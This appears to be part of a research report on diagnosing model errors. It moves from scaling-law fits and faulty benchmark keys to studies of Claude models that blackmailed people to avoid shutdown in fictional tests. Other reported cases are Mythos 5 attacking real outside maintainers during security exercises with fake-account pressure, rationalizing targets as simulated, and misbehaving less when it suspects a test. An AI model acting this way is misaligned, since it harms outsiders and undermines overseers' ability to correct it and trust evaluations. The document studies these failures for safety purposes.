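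Model size and data should vary separately across the runs used to fit a scaling law, because when they rise together the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted $A$ for Wikipedia text was about 4.26 million with one design of the runs and 239 with another. Each model also needs good training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million weights. They saw no scaling law when they tried four settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the fitted curve against runs left out of the fit and looking for systematic errors.

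All these fits are to the average loss over a large body of text. Error rates on particular tasks are less regular, and Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. The shop should not expect the error rate on 200 refund questions to follow the formula closely.

### What a floor can hide

Suppose the shop does find a real floor, with 30 percent of refund answers marked wrong at every model size and amount of data. The models may be correct, and 30 percent of the test's answers may come from outdated help pages. Or every model in the series may have learned to please angry customers, who send 30 percent of the questions. Both explanations produce the same curve, so training a larger model on more of the same data would not tell them apart.

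Leftover errors on real benchmarks are often a mixture of faults in the test and real mistakes by the model. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong, corrected false answer keys and removed ambiguous questions. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures were faults in the test. Some of the real errors that remained had a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85 percent of the time, which a developer would have missed by dismissing the remaining errors as noise.

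Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning method misses an error in the answer key when all the models agree with the key, because nobody then inspects the question.

Models from different developers can be compared to look for shared faults, but their errors are often correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give one in three. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for company. If another company's model also answers "60 days", the error may still come from text that both models learned from.

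In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method can't distinguish them from two models that are right. The method would probably miss the refund assistant's error, since its answer of "60 days" is wrong but consistent.

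They also measured how much it helps to choose a model from another family. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, this lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. The share changed little because much of the overlap comes from how often each model errs. Two models that each accept 30 percent of false claims would both accept 9 percent of them even if their errors were independent.

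### From a result to a probability

A result can change the odds of each explanation without proving any of them. Suppose the shop initially considers the three explanations equally likely. It then rewards the assistant for abstaining, and the assistant stops giving wrong answers about electronics but still answers other questions. The shop guesses that the probability of this result is 0.1 if the cause is a capability limit, 0.8 if it is unresolved uncertainty and 0.2 if it is a misgeneralized objective. All these numbers are invented.

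Because the starting odds are equal, the new probability of each explanation is its own number divided by the sum of the three. For unresolved uncertainty, that is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2} = 0.73$$

The other two explanations get 0.09 and 0.18. The shop would now have good reason to add dates to its help pages before trying anything else.

But the guess of 0.1 is doubtful. In the puzzle experiment, errors that came from limited skill almost disappeared when abstaining was rewarded. If the probability under a capability limit is 0.7 instead, the same result favors a capability limit much more than the guess implies.

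| | Capability limit | Unresolved uncertainty | Misgeneralized objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result, first guess | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the explanation | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Probability of the result, revised guess | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the explanation | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

With the revised guess, the experiment barely separates a capability limit from uncertainty. If a capability limit were the true cause, the errors would disappear in seven cases out of ten, and a shop that kept the first guess would then give that cause a probability of only 9 percent.

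The wrong guess also distorts the conclusion when the errors remain. The first guess then gives probabilities of 0.47 for a capability limit, 0.11 for uncertainty and 0.42 for a wrong objective. The revised guess gives 0.23, 0.15 and 0.62, so the most likely explanation changes from a capability limit to a wrong objective.

A second experiment can help separate the two nearly tied explanations. Suppose the errors also disappear in a larger model trained on the same data, and the shop gives this result a probability of 0.5 under a capability limit, 0.1 under uncertainty and 0.2 under a wrong objective. Multiplying these numbers by the revised probabilities and rescaling gives 0.74, 0.17 and 0.09. This step assumes that, whichever explanation is true, the first result does not affect the chance of the second, which would be false if both experiments used the same faulty answer key. The calculation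 also assumes that only one explanation is true, so a shop that suspects two causes at once should add the combination as a fourth possibility.

The shop could make better guesses by planting each fault on purpose. It could build ten small assistants with contradictory help pages, ten with a missing fact and ten with a reward for pleasing answers, then run each experiment on all of them and count how often each result occurs for each fault. Ten assistants per fault would give only rough estimates, and faults in small models may respond differently from those in a large one. Still, these estimates seem much safer than numbers chosen because they sound reasonable.

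### Fixes that hold only where the training took place

Any of these experiments can produce a fix that works on the test and fails elsewhere. One of the 2019 experiments used a reading test with a misleading sentence added to the end of each passage. Training on 400 such passages closed more than 60 percent of the gap, but Liu, Schwartz and Smith think the network probably took advantage of the sentence always coming last. Later work on conditional misalignment found a similar problem in much larger models, whose bad behavior returned when a cue from the original training appeared. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses the danger that a model fits the quirks of the challenge examples.

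To expose such a fix, the shop has to keep whole contexts out of training, such as a product type, a customer mood or a channel, because new questions of the same kind will not reveal it. Suppose the shop trains the assistant on angry emails about headphones and then tests it on angry chats about cameras. If the assistant fails, changing one feature at a time helps show why. If it gets cameras wrong even when the customer is calm, it has probably learned a narrow rule about headphones. If it is right for calm customers and wrong for angry ones, the proxy goal is the better explanation.

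Some fixes do carry over. Mohamadi and colleagues found that abstention learned on one set of medical questions also worked on another set that the model had not seen. But both sets were medical exam questions, so this was a fairly easy test.

Failures that are rare within a context take many questions to find, and running more tests won't cover a cue that nobody thinks to include.

### Which test to run first

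Checking the answer key takes only staff time, and sampling repeated answers takes little computing, so both should come before any training. The table orders the training experiments by their likely cost to the shop. The last column shows whether researchers have used each change to investigate why a model fails; making the change for another purpose doesn't count.

| Order | Experiment | Main cost | Evidence for its use as a diagnostic |
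|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few correct demonstrations | One short run | Tried on language models |
| 2 | More data of the same kind | Several short runs on parts of the existing data | Derived from theory |
| 3 | Distinguishing examples | Writing and checking unusual conversations | Tried on language models |
| 4 | A larger model | A longer run, and higher costs in use | Tried on language models |
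| 5 | A reward for abstaining | Reward training with a reliable grader | Derived from theory |
| 6 | Resetting weights, or training afresh | Access to the weights and extensive retraining | Tried only in small systems |

An experiment labeled "Tried" has not necessarily separated all three explanations. The work with demonstrations distinguishes revealing an ability from teaching it, and the 2019 method distinguishes weak data from a weak model. For proxy goals, the most controlled experiments with distinguishing examples used small agents in mazes. Researchers have trained language models to abstain to reduce errors, but the idea that the result can identify the cause of those errors is an inference from how the scoring works. The idea that the terms of the scaling formula can identify a cause is also an inference.

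The order of the experiments can change with circumstances. A shop that rents its model may have no access to the weights but be able to switch to a larger model in an afternoon. If its staff already keep a file of angry conversations, it could start with distinguishing examples. The shop can also stop early if a change removes the errors in contexts outside the training, because it then has a working remedy, even if two explanations for the old errors remain possible.

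## Tests of belief and objective in large language models

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated why Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed people in fictional tests and attacked real computer systems during security exercises. They wanted to know whether the models had misunderstood their situation or were pursuing something they shouldn't. Some researchers changed the training and checked whether behavior improved in unrelated situations. Others left the weights alone and changed the information given to the model. If a mistaken belief causes an attack, correcting the belief should stop it.

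### Training on the test and training on something else

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model works on its own and can reach a goal by unethical means. In one, the model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

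The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. They then used answers that also explained the assistant's values, which worked much better. Finally, they tried ordinary chats in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Added training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned (%) |
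|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists and explains its values | 29 | About 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | About 1 |

The last two methods look equally good on these tests, but their results differed in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of failures. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who measured only blackmail would have overestimated the improvement.

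A capability limit probably doesn't explain the original behavior, because the 3 million tokens of advice were very few compared with pretraining and never showed the model acting in such a dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues instead attribute the behavior to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without software tools. The objectives "behave well" and "behave well in a chat" therefore fit the training data about equally well.

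That gap can't be the whole explanation, because the advice examples were also chats without tools. Their effect depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent. The result favors the explanation that the model has a fixable inductive bias and generalizes narrowly from examples of good conduct unless they also give the reasons for it.

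The researchers also considered whether reward training had taught the model to misbehave. They think it had not, because alignment improved during reward training even in a model without the new data. But that experiment used only training tasks meant to make models harmless, so it provides little evidence about whether rewards for coding or other skills had encouraged the behavior.

### Changing what a model expects of an AI

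Alternatively, the model may treat the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as a science-fiction writer might. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Few of these texts resembled the tests, but a large, well-made set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reward training.

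This is harder to classify as a change of belief or of objective. The texts may have corrected the model's prediction of what an AI in a story would do, or they may have changed the character it adopts everywhere. The smaller model also improved on a broader audit, which fits a change of character slightly better. But audit scenarios are also invented, so a model could treat them as fiction too.

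In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that good examples do not fully determine a model's objective. They trained models on documents about the models' intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The fine-tuning examples were therefore compatible with more than one objective, and the earlier training determined which one a model adopted.

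Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was later more pessimistic. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The advice and constitution results are exceptions, at least on the audits used, but the training on similar dilemmas and the conditional misalignment described earlier fit this pattern well.

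### Replaying an attack with the facts corrected

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve hidden text from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers allowed access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

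The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a belief that these people were simulated explained the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets and that an attack would affect real people.

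They ran nine versions, with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications, 25 times each. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, counting runs in which it only prepared an attack. With 25 runs, it remains possible that it would stop up to about 11 percent of the time. Even so, if the attack had depended on a simple belief that nobody real was involved, the attack rate should have fallen as the answers changed.

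A direct order did have a large effect. When the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The clarifications already said that the target was real and out of scope, so the order probably worked by adding a prohibition, not by supplying a missing fact. The order also came at the end of the summary, where it may have influenced the model more.

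### What the model's answers leave open

A model's answer to a direct question may not show what it concludes while working. In runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted Mythos 5 after every turn to ask about the maintainer. As the attack went on, the model more often said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those 25 runs. It judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, supported a link in one, and did neither in six. Mythos 5 may therefore have held a false belief during the attack, but the attack seems to have helped sustain that belief.

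The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use them too. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a general lack of reasoning ability doesn't explain them.

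All the bad arguments favored the conclusion that let the attack continue, which is some evidence that the model's task biased its reasoning. But the maintainer was a real person, so the true answer was easier to support with good arguments. A matching test could use a simulated target that the model would benefit from calling real. This could show whether the bias follows the model's task or is just a general tendency to assume that targets are simulated.

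The wording of the question also affected the result. When the researchers asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison said yes in situations where they often attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). For the others, the leading wording of the first question may explain part of the apparent contradiction.

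Järviniemi and colleagues think the underlying motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but they describe their evidence about training as indirect. They also suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model could have learned the right answer to an ethics question without learning to apply it during such tasks.

### Four incidents and several kinds of mistake

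Anthropic had meanwhile found incidents of its own, in which four Claude models broke into outside systems during exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) covered three of the incidents. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

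Anthropic revised this view in September, in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The assessment examines three of the four incidents in depth.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from that run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the run had clearly labeled only about 1 percent that way. The model could recognize evidence of real systems, so not knowing what they look like does not explain the error.

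The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The table shows how the models responded.

| Model | What the researchers added | Change in conduct | Explanation favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the surroundings were real | Little change, although it said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11% | Something other than a simple mistaken belief |
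| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it had reached the public internet | Stopped pursuing its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays | Belief has some influence |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against it in 67% of replays instead of 69% | It already thought the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% instead of 69% | A mistaken belief about permission |
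| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Backed off in 100% instead of 5.5% | A mistaken belief that the target was simulated |

Anthropic has not released the third model. For the last row, the researchers wrote a conclusion into the model's reasoning, so the row shows what happens once the model has accepted it. Getting the model to reach that conclusion from evidence was much harder.

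Opus 4.7 made a fairly ordinary mistake. The target shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise, and the model assumed it had permission to attack. It questioned this assumption in only 1.5 percent of replays, yet it always conceded that it lacked permission when the researchers asked who had granted it. The model was wrong about a fact it could have checked, so correcting the belief helps but does not excuse the failure to check.

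The plain statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's replays, whereas 16 clarifications did not stop it in AISI's. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic intervened before the model had committed to its plan, while AISI's replays began when the model was well into its attack. Anthropic also tested a reminder to stay within the assigned targets. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three turns of its own work came in between. Much of this behavior could come from a tendency to continue whatever the model has started, without any stable wish to attack.

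The internal research model's behavior is further evidence for that view. Its assigned target had shut down, and it had no way to end the task. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it quit without penalty, it quit within four turns of losing the target in every replay. This is evidence against an objective of attacking outsiders, but it is still consistent with an objective of finishing the task whenever quitting isn't an option.

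Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity for signs of unspoken doubt. In 44 of 234 cases where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, one tool that translates this activity into text indicated that they were real. The tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The result does not establish that the model knew the truth and hid it.

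### How training could produce the habit

Many of the tasks used to train Claude models with reinforcement learning are simulations. A model that learned to conclude "this is probably a simulation" would usually have been right in training but wrong on the open internet. That part of the error could be a reasonable response to the training data. Learning to treat reckless acts as acceptable because the surroundings are simulated is a separate and worse problem.

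Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts with this justification in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in computer tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. The acts became less common as training went on, so the researchers could not show that the rewards had encouraged them. The researchers also found no single root cause.

A comparison of two training runs gives more evidence about the remedy. Anthropic built tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. These tasks are distinguishing examples (see the table of interventions in the previous section). Ordinary tasks reward "finish the task" and "finish the task within its limits" equally, but a model can finish an impossible task only by breaking its limits.

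Anthropic left the early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. It trained another version from the same intermediate copy of the model, using a broader set of alignment tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the intermediate copy averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with more alignment tasks about 2.8.

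This favors a misgeneralized objective over a lack of ability, since a change in training reduced the fault without a larger model. But each average came from 12 invented scenarios run five times, and another model scored them. The broader set may have taught several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the impossible tasks alone.

### When a lower error rate means a recognized test

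Newer Claude models misbehave less in these tests, but they also more often suspect that someone is testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models showed much more awareness of being tested.

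Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If the share of runs in which it suspects a test rises from 2 to 95 percent, the measured attack rate falls from 59 to 3 percent, even though the model would act the same as before when it thinks nobody is checking. These figures are invented, apart from the 60 and the 2. The actual improvement may well be partly genuine, but the measured rate alone isn't enough to determine how much.

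Comparing only the runs without stated suspicion would help somewhat, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate of recognition during the runs is probably between 2 and 45 percent.

A low rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in these exercises, but its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The two models scored almost the same, but a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 with the same inclinations might score much worse.

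Believing that the surroundings are fake can instead raise the rate of harmful actions. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had correctly said it believed that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models reached that conclusion less often and did less harm when they reached it, which is some evidence of real improvement. Opus 5's rate was much higher than in AISI's exercises, but that difference is less informative because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and its automated tester actively tried to provoke them.

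The replays have this weakness too, since they simulated a real incident. In just 9 percent of AISI's replays, Mythos 5 considered whether the results of its actions were simulated, so such suspicion probably doesn't explain its conduct there. GPT-6 Astra was much harder to assess. In the 100 exercises, it said in 89 percent of runs that the results were fabricated, and it attacked in 32 percent.

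Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that nothing around it is real, because the models in the original incidents called real surroundings simulated. They also cite an OpenAI report that a model expressed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic.
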